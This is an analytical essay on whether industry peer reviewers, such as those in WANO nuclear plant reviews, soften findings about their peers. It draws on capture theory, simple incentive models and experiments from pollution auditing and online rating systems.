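# Collegial capture: whether industry peer reviewers soften their criticism of one another

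## How industry peer review works and what softening would look like

In industry peer review, people who do the same work at other organisations examine an organisation and report on its strengths and weaknesses. Nuclear operators review one another's power plants in this way, and US accounting firms review one another's audit practices. They rely on peers because expertise is scarce. The people best able to judge a reactor's control-room crew have mostly worked in a control room themselves, which also makes them the crew's colleagues. They went through similar training, they may one day apply for a job at the plant they are examining, and staff from that plant may review theirs in a few years. Getting an outside opinion on a frontier AI model (one of the most capable at a given time) is difficult for the same reason, since much of the necessary expertise is inside the few companies that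 build such models.

The suspicion that reviewers in that position go easy on one another is natural, but it is harder to check than one might expect, largely because of how a review works.

### A WANO review, step by step

Nuclear operators keep their peer review reports private but have published a good deal about the procedure. They founded their international body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989 in response to the Chernobyl accident. Its reviews closely follow those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US operators set up in 1979. WANO's chairman, Zack Pate, still described the reviews as voluntary at the US nuclear regulator's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002). Members now have to host one every four years, with a follow-up after two years, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). WANO had reviewed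 operating stations 618 times by the end of 2014, including 46 times that year, by the count in its *2014 Year-End Highlights Report*.

Even when a review is obligatory, it begins with a request. For a new reactor, the utility's chief executive writes to the director of a WANO regional centre 18 to 24 months before the visit, according to WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guideline for plant managers. About 18 months before the visit, management sets up a preparation team, which has each department assess itself against WANO's standards and fix what it can. The plant also sends the reviewers background material, including the results of that self-assessment.

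Most of the reviewers come from other operators. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant who joined his first WANO review in 2013, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the team leader must have reached the level of plant manager or similar. Up to 25 others join, each with at least five years in the industry and a rank such as department head or shift manager. WANO tries to include someone from each of its four regions, but the pool of qualified, available reviewers can be narrower than this suggests. Nuclear Engineering International reported that one team reviewing Zaporizhzhia included people from operators in Hungary, Russia, Armenia, Iran and Ukraine. All five countries run reactors of Soviet or Russian design. Under the 2025 guideline, the host plant also names a senior employee who works as a full-time member of the team, attends its meetings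 and challenges its conclusions.

The team spends at least ten long working days on site. Reviewers pair up to cover an area such as operations, maintenance or chemistry, though they often split up to see more. They watch people work, tour the plant, interview staff and read documents. Each reviewer's counterpart, the senior manager for that area, goes through the observation notes and corrects factual errors.

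*Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) draws on WANO's documents and talks with its staff to describe what happens to an observation next, the stage that matters most here. The reviewer brings the observation to the team's daily meeting, where colleagues challenge it by asking "so what", meaning why it would matter for safety. The team groups the remaining observations under fewer headings and tries to agree on their importance, and the leader makes blunt statements more diplomatic. In the final week, an "exit representative" joins to make sure that the reviewers understand and agree on the issues in the draft.

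A weakness that makes it into the report is called an "area for improvement". Kovynev describes it as a gap between the plant and excellence that harms, or could harm, safety or reliability. Many other observations stay in the reviewers' notes, which cover a range of gaps the team chose not to write up. The plant can receive these notes as a separate package at the end. WANO advises plants to control who sees this package, because people unfamiliar with the process could misread the details.

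Before leaving, the team briefs the station's managers and seeks their agreement on the facts behind each conclusion. The leader and the exit representative then finish the report, which took three to five weeks when Wahlström and colleagues described the process. The leader presents it to the chief executive and the station manager at an exit meeting. Regional centre staff who did not take part in the review check the findings for consistency. WANO also gives the plant a confidential numerical rating, as INPO does in the United States.

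Wahlström and colleagues name the station manager as the customer of a WANO peer review. The reviewed companies also fund WANO, paying annual fees to the London office and to their regional centres, according to WANO's *Who Are Our Members*. The visiting reviewers receive nothing beyond their direct costs, and their employers lend them out of goodwill. WANO reviewers therefore have no fee to lose by being harsh, unlike auditing firms, which are paid by the clients they audit. However, the reviewed companies govern WANO. The chief executive of the largest member in each region automatically sits on the governing board, according to WANO's *Governance and Structure*.

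Only the host utility and WANO's regional centres receive the report. Kovynev argues that the people who do the daily work at a plant will tell reviewers more if they trust them, and that publicity would reduce both the amount and the quality of what they say. This is a serious argument, and he could have added that a reviewer has one less reason to soften a report that no journalist or regulator will read. But confidentiality also means that hardly anyone outside those organisations can compare the report with the plant.

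The friendliness is deliberate and openly acknowledged. Kovynev lists "partners, not inspectors" as one of the main rules for reviewers. In *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, a 1997 legal study, Washington described the "nonconfrontational and collegial spirit" of such reviews and thought that a collegial process, together with peer pressure and public scrutiny, could be effective in getting operators to meet safety standards. Collegiality gives reviewers access and gets people to talk to them, but whether it also leads to fewer findings is a separate question.

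### Collegial capture and its neighbours

Collegial capture is the weakening of a reviewer's judgement or report by shared norms, career ties or the expectation of return reviews. It differs from corruption, in which a reviewer takes money to drop a finding, and from following a superior's instructions to drop it. A reviewer under collegial capture may sincerely think he is being fair. But he knows that the maintenance backlog at his own plant is at least as long, he has come to like his counterpart, and he would want the benefit of the doubt when his own turn comes (reciprocity).

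The better-known idea is regulatory capture, in which a state regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version in 1971, and he and his followers looked mainly at material inducements such as political donations and the prospect of a well-paid industry job. James Kwak, a law professor, later described cultural capture, which needs no such inducement. As ProMarket summarised his work, it operates through group identity, status and personal relationships, so regulators lean towards the views of people they see as their own kind, look up to or know socially.

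Kwak's account fits peer reviewers rather well, except that a regulator has to come to identify with the industry, whereas a peer reviewer already belongs to it. WANO picked him for that reason. He also has no public office to betray, since he openly works for an operator and the plant invited him. "Capture" is in that respect a slightly odd word for the risk that the plant gets a less honest or less perceptive opinion than it asked for.

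Collegial capture is different from incompetence. A reviewer who cannot read a maintenance log is as likely to miss problems at a stranger's plant as at a friend's. Calling a weak report collegial capture means claiming that an equally skilled reviewer, without the ties or the shared habits, would have found or reported more.

### Four reasons why a report may lack a weakness

Suppose operators at a plant regularly silence a recurring alarm without looking into it, and the review report contains nothing about alarms.

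There may have been no weakness to report. Perhaps engineers had already traced the alarm to a faulty sensor and told crews to silence it until the next shutdown. Or the plant may have had a real problem and fixed it before the team arrived, so a clean report after 18 months of preparation can be accurate. Wahlström and colleagues note that some plants assess themselves beforehand partly to reduce the number of observations. Under the 2025 guideline, the desired outcome for a new reactor is a review with no safety-significant gaps.

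The weakness may have been outside the review's scope. According to Nuclear Plant Journal, WANO does not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it, so a WANO team would have no reason to report a problem with where the designers put the sensor.

The reviewers may not have seen it, because the alarm might not have sounded for two weeks. Or they might have watched an operator in the control room silence it and thought nothing of it, because crews do the same at home. That would be a shared blind spot, a weakness that reviewers from one industry miss because they all learned to regard it as normal. Peer review seems especially open to this because, as Wahlström and colleagues point out, reviewers compare what they see with an implicit norm drawn from their own experience. The three suggested that WANO might occasionally bring in safety managers from airlines, offshore work, chemicals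 or health care. WANO's policy at the time was to invite only people from other nuclear plants, which they considered important for trust.

The reviewers may instead have seen the problem and toned it down. One of them wrote the alarm in a notebook, but by the exit meeting it had been left out, grouped with lesser gaps or reworded as an opportunity to strengthen alarm response. Only this is a softened finding, meaning that reviewers saw a weakness but treated it more mildly than the evidence warranted, by omitting it, downgrading it or using gentler wording. A team that asks "so what" and drops a trivial observation has done its job. Someone sitting in on the meeting could struggle to distinguish this from dropping a serious observation because the counterpart looked upset, since the two conversations might be very similar.

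Collegial capture can lead reviewers to miss the same problems as well as soften their findings, and the two need different remedies. Anonymity may embolden a reviewer who is holding back criticism, but it doesn't help one who never noticed the problem. A reviewer from aviation may immediately notice an alarm that industry reviewers overlook, but still keep quiet about it.

Auditing researchers have a compact way to express the split. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite a definition that Linda DeAngelo proposed in 1981: audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. In symbols,

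P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery).

The expected number of findings from a plant review is roughly W × s × d × r, where W is the number of real weaknesses, s the share within the review's scope, d the share of those that the reviewers notice, and r the share of noticed weaknesses that they report at full strength. Softening lowers only r, but different combinations of these terms can produce the same number of findings. At a plant with 20 weaknesses, all within scope, reviewers who notice 90% and report half of those at full strength will produce 9 findings, as will reviewers who notice half and report 90% of those. A team that notices and reports everything will also produce 9 findings if the plant has only 9 weaknesses, all within scope.

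### What a test needs

A mild report, or even a series of them, therefore doesn't show whether reviewers softened their criticism. Wahlström and colleagues foresaw that WANO's reviews might one day yield very few observations, and they suggested that either the plants had improved or they had learned which questions the reviewers ask. Softening would be a third explanation, and a falling number of observations is consistent with all three.

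Research on regulatory capture has faced the same difficulty. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that any regulatory decision has several sufficient explanations, which makes the influence of social ties hard to isolate. He called this the identification problem. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars diagnose capture far too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only that one interested observer predicted it. The same caution applies to peer review. Reviewers have friends at the plant and expect a return visit, which gives them a motive to soften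 their criticism. That motive is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that they do so.

One way to detect softening is to compare the peer review with an independent examination of the same plant, which has to cover the same ground at about the same time. If the second examiners find a serious weakness that the peers left out, though it was within their scope, the peers either missed it or toned it down. To tell which, one needs evidence of what the peers knew, such as notes, drafts or testimony. WANO's observation packages would be close to ideal, since they contain gaps that the team saw but did not write up. WANO's follow-up visits are a poor substitute for an independent examination, because they come two years later, concentrate on the areas already in the report and often include some of the original reviewers.

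The background of whoever checks the peers' work also matters. In US auditing, that is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of accounting firms. The accounting researcher Aobdia notes that its inspectors are all experienced former auditors. That background helps them recognise a poor audit, but it probably also means they share some of the profession's ideas about what is normal. If they find many more problems than the peers did, that is strong evidence against the peers' reviews. If they agree with the peers, that is good evidence that the peers didn't soften their criticism, but weaker evidence that the profession has no shared blind spot.

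The other way is to compare reviewers who have different ties to the organisations they review. If reviewers who expect a return visit write milder reports than equally skilled reviewers who do not, on comparable subjects, the ties are the likely cause. But organisations seldom assign reviewers at random. Well-run plants may attract well-connected reviewers, in which case mild reports and close ties would go together without any softening. Harsher reports from reviewers without ties are also not necessarily more accurate. Wahlström and colleagues heard of team members who objected strongly to a practice mainly because it was unfamiliar to them.

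Experimenters can avoid the assignment problem by randomizing who is anonymous, who will meet again and who pays. In auditing, peer reviews can be compared with later inspections. The evidence from nuclear power consists of case histories and an occasional second assessment. In other fields, from science to factory inspection, researchers can compare reviewers who have different ties to those they review. The record for frontier AI developers is still short.

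## Theory: reasons for peers to hold back and reasons to speak

A reviewer who has found a serious weakness still has to decide whether to press it. Let B be everything he gains by reporting it at full strength, from a safer industry to a clear conscience. Reporting has an immediate social cost, S, such as a tense meeting with a counterpart he has worked alongside for two weeks. It may also have a later cost. With probability p, the organisation he criticised will one day review his own, and L is the loss he expects if it retaliates. He reports the finding when

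B > S + p × L.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real review, so the model gives no estimate of how often reviewers keep quiet. It is useful mainly for seeing what happens when one of the quantities changes.

### Retaliation and the size of the pool

Suppose N organisations review one another, an organiser picks one of them at random to carry out each review, and the reviewer looks ahead to the next k reviews of his own organisation. Each has a 1/(N − 1) chance of bringing in the organisation he has just criticised, so the chance of at least one return visit is

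p = 1 − (1 − 1/(N − 1))^k.

On WANO's four-year cycle, k = 3 covers about the next twelve years. Over that period, p is about 58% in a pool of five and about 2.5% in a pool of 120, roughly WANO's membership in 2012. If B = 4, S = 2 and L = 10 in arbitrary units, the expected loss from reporting is 7.8 in the pool of five, which is more than B, so the reviewer keeps quiet. In the pool of 120 it is 2.25, which is less than B, so he speaks. With these values, he would speak only in pools of 15 or more.

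Real schemes depart from these assumptions. An organiser can forbid return reviews, which makes p zero, or pair organisations permanently, which makes p one. The effective pool may also be much smaller than the membership. If only 15 organisations operate a certain reactor design and all the reviewers for it come from those 15, p is about 20%.

The most doubtful assumption is that only the criticised organisation will hold a grudge. If word gets around that a reviewer is harsh, any future team might be hostile, so p is close to one however large the pool, and a large pool no longer protects candid reviewers.

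When a team of m members from m different organisations replaces a sole reviewer, the chance of meeting a given organisation at the next review rises from 1/(N − 1) to m/(N − 1). With 20 members and N = 120, p rises from 2.5% to 42%. But one hostile member in twenty can do less damage than a sole reviewer. If L shrinks to a twentieth, the expected loss is 2.1% of the original L, slightly less than before. L may not shrink that much, because WANO's reviewers work in pairs on areas such as maintenance, and a hostile reviewer may largely decide what the report contains about his area. If he could do half the damage of a sole reviewer, the expected loss would be 21% of the original L. Most readers of a team report also can't tell who raised which point, but the maintenance manager whose department the pair inspected probably can.

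### Career ties and courtesy

Retaliation mostly hurts the reviewer's employer, whereas career ties affect him personally. A shift manager who hopes to move to the plant he is reviewing has something to lose even if that plant will never review his own. One can add a term q × J to the expected harm from criticizing, where q is the chance that he will want a job there and J is how much a bad impression would hurt him. In finance, Kwak (2014) reports in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, 148 former employees of US regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. A peer reviewer already works in the industry he reviews, so he only has to change jobs within it. Criticism may not always hurt his prospects, however. A plant manager who wants a stricter maintenance department might hire the reviewer who embarrassed the old one.

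Cultural capture does not depend on career hopes. Kwak's evidence includes experiments in which people favoured members of their own group even when the experimenters had formed the groups arbitrarily. Trainee Swiss army officers trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them at random. Two people who have both run a control room have much more in common than officers placed together by chance. In another study, a supermarket cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues behind her, who could watch her work, but not if their shifts rarely overlapped. Kwak infers that she cared about the opinion of people she would meet again.

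Courtesy is a simpler reason to hold back. Kwak quotes the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who suggest that regulators cooperate with firms because they want "a conflict-free work life". A visiting reviewer must feel the same desire. The model includes it in S, so it remains even when return reviews are impossible and the reviewer is about to retire, and enlarging the pool does not reduce it.

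Group identity need not make a reviewer favour the plant. Kwak contrasts financial regulators, who tended to identify with banks, with staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who probably had strong views about protecting the environment before they joined. People have several identities, and the situation affects which one guides their behaviour. A visiting reviewer can see himself as a fellow operator who knows how hard the job is, or as someone responsible for the safety of the whole industry, and theory alone doesn't settle which identity will guide him.

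Some writers argue that close contact changes what officials perceive as well as what they are willing to say. The economist Willem Buiter used the term "cognitive regulatory capture" for regulators who absorb an industry's view of reality "as if by osmosis". The equivalent in peer review is a blind spot that reviewers share with the people they review.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose each of n reviewers notices a given fault with probability d, independently of the others, except that with probability s the fault is of a kind their whole industry has learned to ignore. The chance that the team misses it is

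s + (1 − s)(1 − d)^n.

With d = 0.5 and n = 5, a team without a shared blind spot misses 3.1% of faults. If s = 0.2, it misses 22.5%. Part of the increase arises because each reviewer now notices 40% of all faults instead of 50%. Five reviewers who each noticed 40% independently would miss 7.8%, so most of the increase comes from their missing the same faults. Doubling the team to ten brings the figure down only to 20.1%, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring it below 20%.

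For this reason, an outsider can help more than another industry expert. Adding a sixth reviewer from the industry lowers the miss rate from 22.5% to 21.3%. A reviewer from aviation who notices only 30% of faults, but notices the ones the industry ignores just as often, would lower it to 15.8% instead.

The best experimental evidence that independent people make the same mistakes comes from software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs to one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random test cases. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and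 the rest succeeded on more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight of the 27 failed together. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

Advocates of running several versions of a program in parallel objected to the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccuracy. The study matters for peer review because it shows that people can fail together without any social pressure, since these programmers had no reason to spare one another. It gives no value of s for plant reviewers. It also suggests a limit on what outsiders can add, because some faults are hard for everyone, whatever their training.

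When several failures share a cause, engineers call them a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, say the nuclear industry took the lead in developing methods for analysing them, and Zio (2025) warns that calculations that omit them can grossly underestimate risk. The industry therefore knows that two backup systems may fail together, and the same reasoning applies to two reviewers with the same training.

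More reviewers could also make each one less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear facilities might reduce security, partly because each guard might leave the work to the others. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three proposed mechanisms. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that extra guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The formula supports Bunn's view. If five reviewers rely on one another so much that d falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the share of faults they miss rises from 22.5% to 33%, which is still much lower than the 60% that a single attentive reviewer would miss.

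### Shared fate and the free-rider objection

The main theoretical reason to expect candour from peers is that an accident at one company can hurt all of them. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's founding chairman said that each licensee was "a hostage of each other licensee". The phrase recurs in the title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a study of US nuclear safety after the accident.

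He had good grounds for saying so. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, recount that in the years after the accident utilities cancelled planned reactors, and the regulator tightened its rules and delayed approval of finished plants. Ferstl (2012) summarises their statistical result as an abnormal fall in US utility stocks, particularly those of companies that had nuclear plants or planned them. Lenders reacted even more broadly. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, found an effect on the extra interest that utilities had to offer across the industry, whether or not they generated nuclear power. But according to *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* accidents, investors lost more on utilities that had a lot of nuclear capacity and were already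 in trouble with the regulator.

The chemical industry provides a longer record. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, the drop was about 1.1%. Across the whole period, an average accident lowered the responsible company's own share price by about 1.4%. One company's accident can therefore hurt its peers, and a disaster can make that effect much stronger.

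A shared interest in preventing accidents may not give an individual reviewer enough reason to speak. Suppose that pressing a finding would cut the chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points, and that such an accident would cost each of 120 organisations $500 million. Pressing the finding is then worth $60 million to the industry but only $500,000 to the reviewer's own organisation. If doing so would also cost that organisation $1 million in soured relations, it is better off keeping quiet and hoping that somebody else speaks, which is the free-rider problem. The reviewer would personally gain little of the $500,000.

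A small pool gives each member a larger stake in preventing accidents. If five organisations shared the same total loss, each would gain $12 million from the finding. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, draw on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value the common good enough to contribute more than their share to it. But a small pool also makes retaliation more likely, so the net effect on candour could go either way.

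King and Lenox tested the free-rider objection on Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that the US chemical industry's trade association adopted in 1989. They followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighting emissions by toxicity and comparing each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and sector. They found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In their main analysis members improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant after they controlled for fixed differences between companies or facilities. Companies that polluted more than their sector's average were more likely to join. King and Lenox warn that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" that hides poor performers.

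This result is fairly strong evidence against the idea that shared fate alone disciplines companies, but it doesn't test peer review. Members of Responsible Care assessed themselves, without outside verification, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code. According to the study itself, INPO had fewer companies to deal with, weaker competition among them and a regulator that could punish uncooperative companies.

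Some evidence also points the other way. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of chemical industry data to examine why such programmes survive. Its results fit the view that companies take part to sustain a generally beneficial institution, rather than to gain an advantage reserved for participants. That goes against the crudest version of the free-rider objection, in which nobody contributes, although joining a scheme is easier than criticising another member of it.

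Companies can also protect a shared reputation without becoming safer. Barnett and King found that the damage to other companies from an average accident became negligible after Responsible Care began, even though earlier research had found that members' pollution improved no faster. They suggest that better communication with the public, before and after accidents, may explain this. If so, shared fate gives peers a reason to reassure outsiders as well as to criticise one another, and a leaked harsh report would undermine that reassurance. An industry under this pressure would want strict reviews and secret reports, which is roughly what WANO has arranged, but secrecy would be just as useful to an industry with lenient reviews.

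An outside threat can give members a more direct reason to act. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King reports that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, together with clear and impartial checks on compliance. Nuñez (2016) uses a mathematical model to study a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry polices itself, when it deals repeatedly with consumers who cannot fully observe its efforts. He identifies five obstacles to the organisation being vigilant at all and shows that public regulation alongside it can strengthen its incentive to be vigilant.

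### Expertise, reputation and rivalry

Peers who soften their findings may still be more useful than honest outsiders. If peers notice 80% of weaknesses and report 60% of those at full strength, the plant learns of 48%. Outsiders who notice 40% and report everything would match them only if the peers suppressed half of what they saw. King and Lenox think that "informed outsiders" may have to apply the sanctions, but concede that becoming informed could be very difficult. The peers' advantage in expertise applies to faults that take experience to recognise, but not to faults that experience has taught people to ignore. This is a reason to use both kinds of reviewer, who would together report 69% of weaknesses if their misses were independent.

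Reviewers could also be candid to earn a reputation for rigour. Companies might promote reviewers who find what others missed, and members of a strict scheme might look down on a colleague who wrote a soft report. Gossip would then encourage candour, because reviewers would be embarrassed to be known as lenient. But this depends on someone being able to tell a thorough report from a lenient one. That is difficult with WANO reports because few people see them, the team shares responsibility for them, and most weaknesses never lead to an accident that would expose the omission. Publishing reports would make reputations easier to earn, but each finding would also do the plant more harm and perhaps make its staff more eager to retaliate.

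Commercial rivals may have the opposite bias. A reviewer whose employer would win customers from a competitor's delay has a reason to exaggerate, and experimenters have tested whether competition makes reviewers harsher. Share prices suggest, however, that a competitor's trouble can also hurt its rivals. Barnett and King cite a study of product recalls in which a drug recall by one company lowered the shares of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. A rival gains only if customers believe that the problem is limited to one firm. Rivalry and collegiality would not cancel out either, because a report that exaggerates a paperwork lapse and plays down a worn valve is wrong about both, even if its overall tone seems about right.

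### What each mechanism predicts

Each of these mechanisms should leave a different trace in the record:

| Mechanism | What one should observe if it is strong |
|---|---|
| Retaliation | Reports are milder when the reviewed organisation is likely to review the reviewer's own, and this gap disappears where return reviews are impossible. |
| Career ties | Reviewers are milder towards attractive employers, especially early in their careers. |
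| Courtesy | Reviewers' notes are harsher than the final report, even when they will never meet the plant's staff again. |
| Shared blind spot | Outsiders find a type of weakness that appears in neither the peers' reports nor their notes, and adding more peers does not help. |
| Shared fate | Reviews become stricter after an accident elsewhere, most of all for weaknesses that could cause a public disaster. |
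| Peer expertise | In the same time on site, peers report more weaknesses that later evidence confirms than outsiders do. |
| Reputation for rigour | Reviewers are stricter when others can identify their work and check it later. |
| Rivalry | Direct competitors report more weaknesses, and a second look confirms a smaller share of them. |

Studying reviewers who are about to retire would be more informative than comparing small pools with large ones, because retaliation and shared fate both grow stronger as the pool shrinks. These reviewers have no next job to protect, and they will be gone before anyone can retaliate against their employer. If their reports are as mild as those of mid-career colleagues working on comparable plants, fear of the consequences is probably not what keeps reviewers quiet, and the main remaining explanations are courtesy and shared blind spots.

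## Controlled experiments on reciprocity, anonymity and who pays the reviewer

Experimenters can separate reviewers' motives without waiting for reviewers to near retirement. The experiments below involved pollution auditors, online traders, journal referees and students. None of them inspects reactors, but several had the same reasons to be lenient as the peer reviewers who do.

### When the plant chooses and pays its auditor

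In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. They infer that auditors often skipped measurements.

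Researchers working with the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

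The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, and the auditors did not expect these checks. For particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An invented figure just under the limit makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

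The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the result. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

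The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit, average pollution, measured separately, was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also enlarge the average difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

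Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the trial cannot separate the effects of its parts. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison is over time and not randomised. The parts probably also depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant if there were no repeat checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win him business if auditors were not randomly assigned.

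Gujarat's auditors had a simpler motive for leniency than collegial capture, since they could lose a customer by reporting honestly. WANO's visiting reviewers receive no fee, so paying them centrally would change little. The repeat checks are more relevant to them. These routinely covered a random fifth of the work, soon enough afterwards that the auditor couldn't easily blame a discrepancy on changes at the plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the whole reform at $1,300 per plant, against benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

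### When the other side can answer

Until 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared on the site immediately. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined 700,000 transactions from the last year or so of that system. Sellers tended to wait for the buyer to rate first. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving a negative one, but about three days after receiving a positive one.

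Open retaliation was rare. Both sides left a bad rating in less than 1.2% of the transactions that both had rated. But Bolton and colleagues argue that the threat of retaliation distorted far more ratings, because unhappy buyers kept quiet or waited for the seller to go first. They cite an estimate that about 21% of transactions left the buyer at least mildly dissatisfied, yet in samples from eBay's US and German sites, buyers gave a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating less than 2% of the time. Reviewers in an industry may therefore be afraid to be candid even if hardly any have suffered for it, because nobody needs to carry out a threat that works.

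They tested whether the rules were the cause by having 192 students trade in a laboratory in Cologne. In each of 60 rounds, three potential buyers bid for an item, and the seller then chose the quality of the item to deliver, from worthless to perfect. Payment was automatic, so buyers could not cheat and sellers had no honest reason to rate them badly. The students took turns at both roles, so a bad rating received as a buyer could hurt them later as a seller.

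One group traded under eBay's rules. A second had to submit any ratings simultaneously, without seeing the other side's. A third used eBay's rules, but buyers could also rate the seller's quality, and the seller did not see that rating before responding. For a given quality and price, buyers who left a rating were about 8 percentage points more likely to make it neutral or negative under either alternative than under eBay's rules. The difference appeared mainly for items of middling quality, while buyers gave nearly worthless goods bad ratings under all three systems.

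If plant reviewers behave similarly, fear of retaliation will rarely keep an obvious hazard out of a report. It will mostly affect weaknesses that a reviewer could justify either reporting or omitting, where an outsider would also find softening hardest to prove.

The alternatives made ratings more informative. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under eBay's rules, but about 80% under either alternative. Trading produced 27% more total value with the extra buyer rating and 16% more with simultaneous rating, though the 16% difference could be due to chance because there were only eight independent groups of traders under each set of rules. Simultaneous rating also made people less willing to rate. Buyers rated 68% of trades instead of 80%, and sellers 34% instead of 60%.

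eBay chose the extra buyer rating. From 2007, buyers could give detailed ratings that the site displayed only as averages, once a seller had at least ten of them, while the old public ratings continued alongside. This produced something researchers rarely get, a protected opinion and a public opinion of the same transaction from the same person. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest detailed ratings also gave the seller a positive public rating. Among those whose detailed ratings averaged two out of five, the share was 30%. These buyers had noticed the problem and kept it out of the rating that could get them into trouble.

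Buyers had reason to be careful about public criticism. When buyers gave the lowest detailed ratings, sellers retaliated against 47% of those who also criticised them publicly, compared with 0.4% of those who gave a positive public rating.

Holtz and Fradkin note in *Tit for Tat?* that platforms can use ratings to remove bad actors, as well as to help users choose whom to deal with, so a bad rating can matter a good deal to the person who receives it. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) describes a large experiment in simultaneous disclosure on Airbnb, where hosts and guests review each other. The site hid reviews in one group until both sides had submitted theirs, and showed each review immediately in the other group. Hiding reviews reduced both retaliation and the exchange of favours, which lowered ratings. One of the three researchers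 worked for Airbnb, though the result was unfavourable to its hosts.

Users whose reviews stayed hidden also wrote more reviews, the opposite of what happened in Cologne. Fradkin and colleagues attribute this to users being curious about what the other person had written and wanting to make their own feedback visible. Simultaneous disclosure does not always make ratings harsher. When RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, adopted it in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but Bolton and colleagues found no significant change in the average rating. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the Airbnb experiment, but it suggests that the size of the effect depends on how much people feared retaliation beforehand.

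Power plants could not easily copy this remedy, because a return review may come years later and nobody would want to keep a safety report sealed until then. Banning return reviews, as US accountants do, removes the same opportunity. A closer equivalent of eBay's solution would be a private rating of the plant that each team member sends to the organiser and the plant sees only as part of an average.

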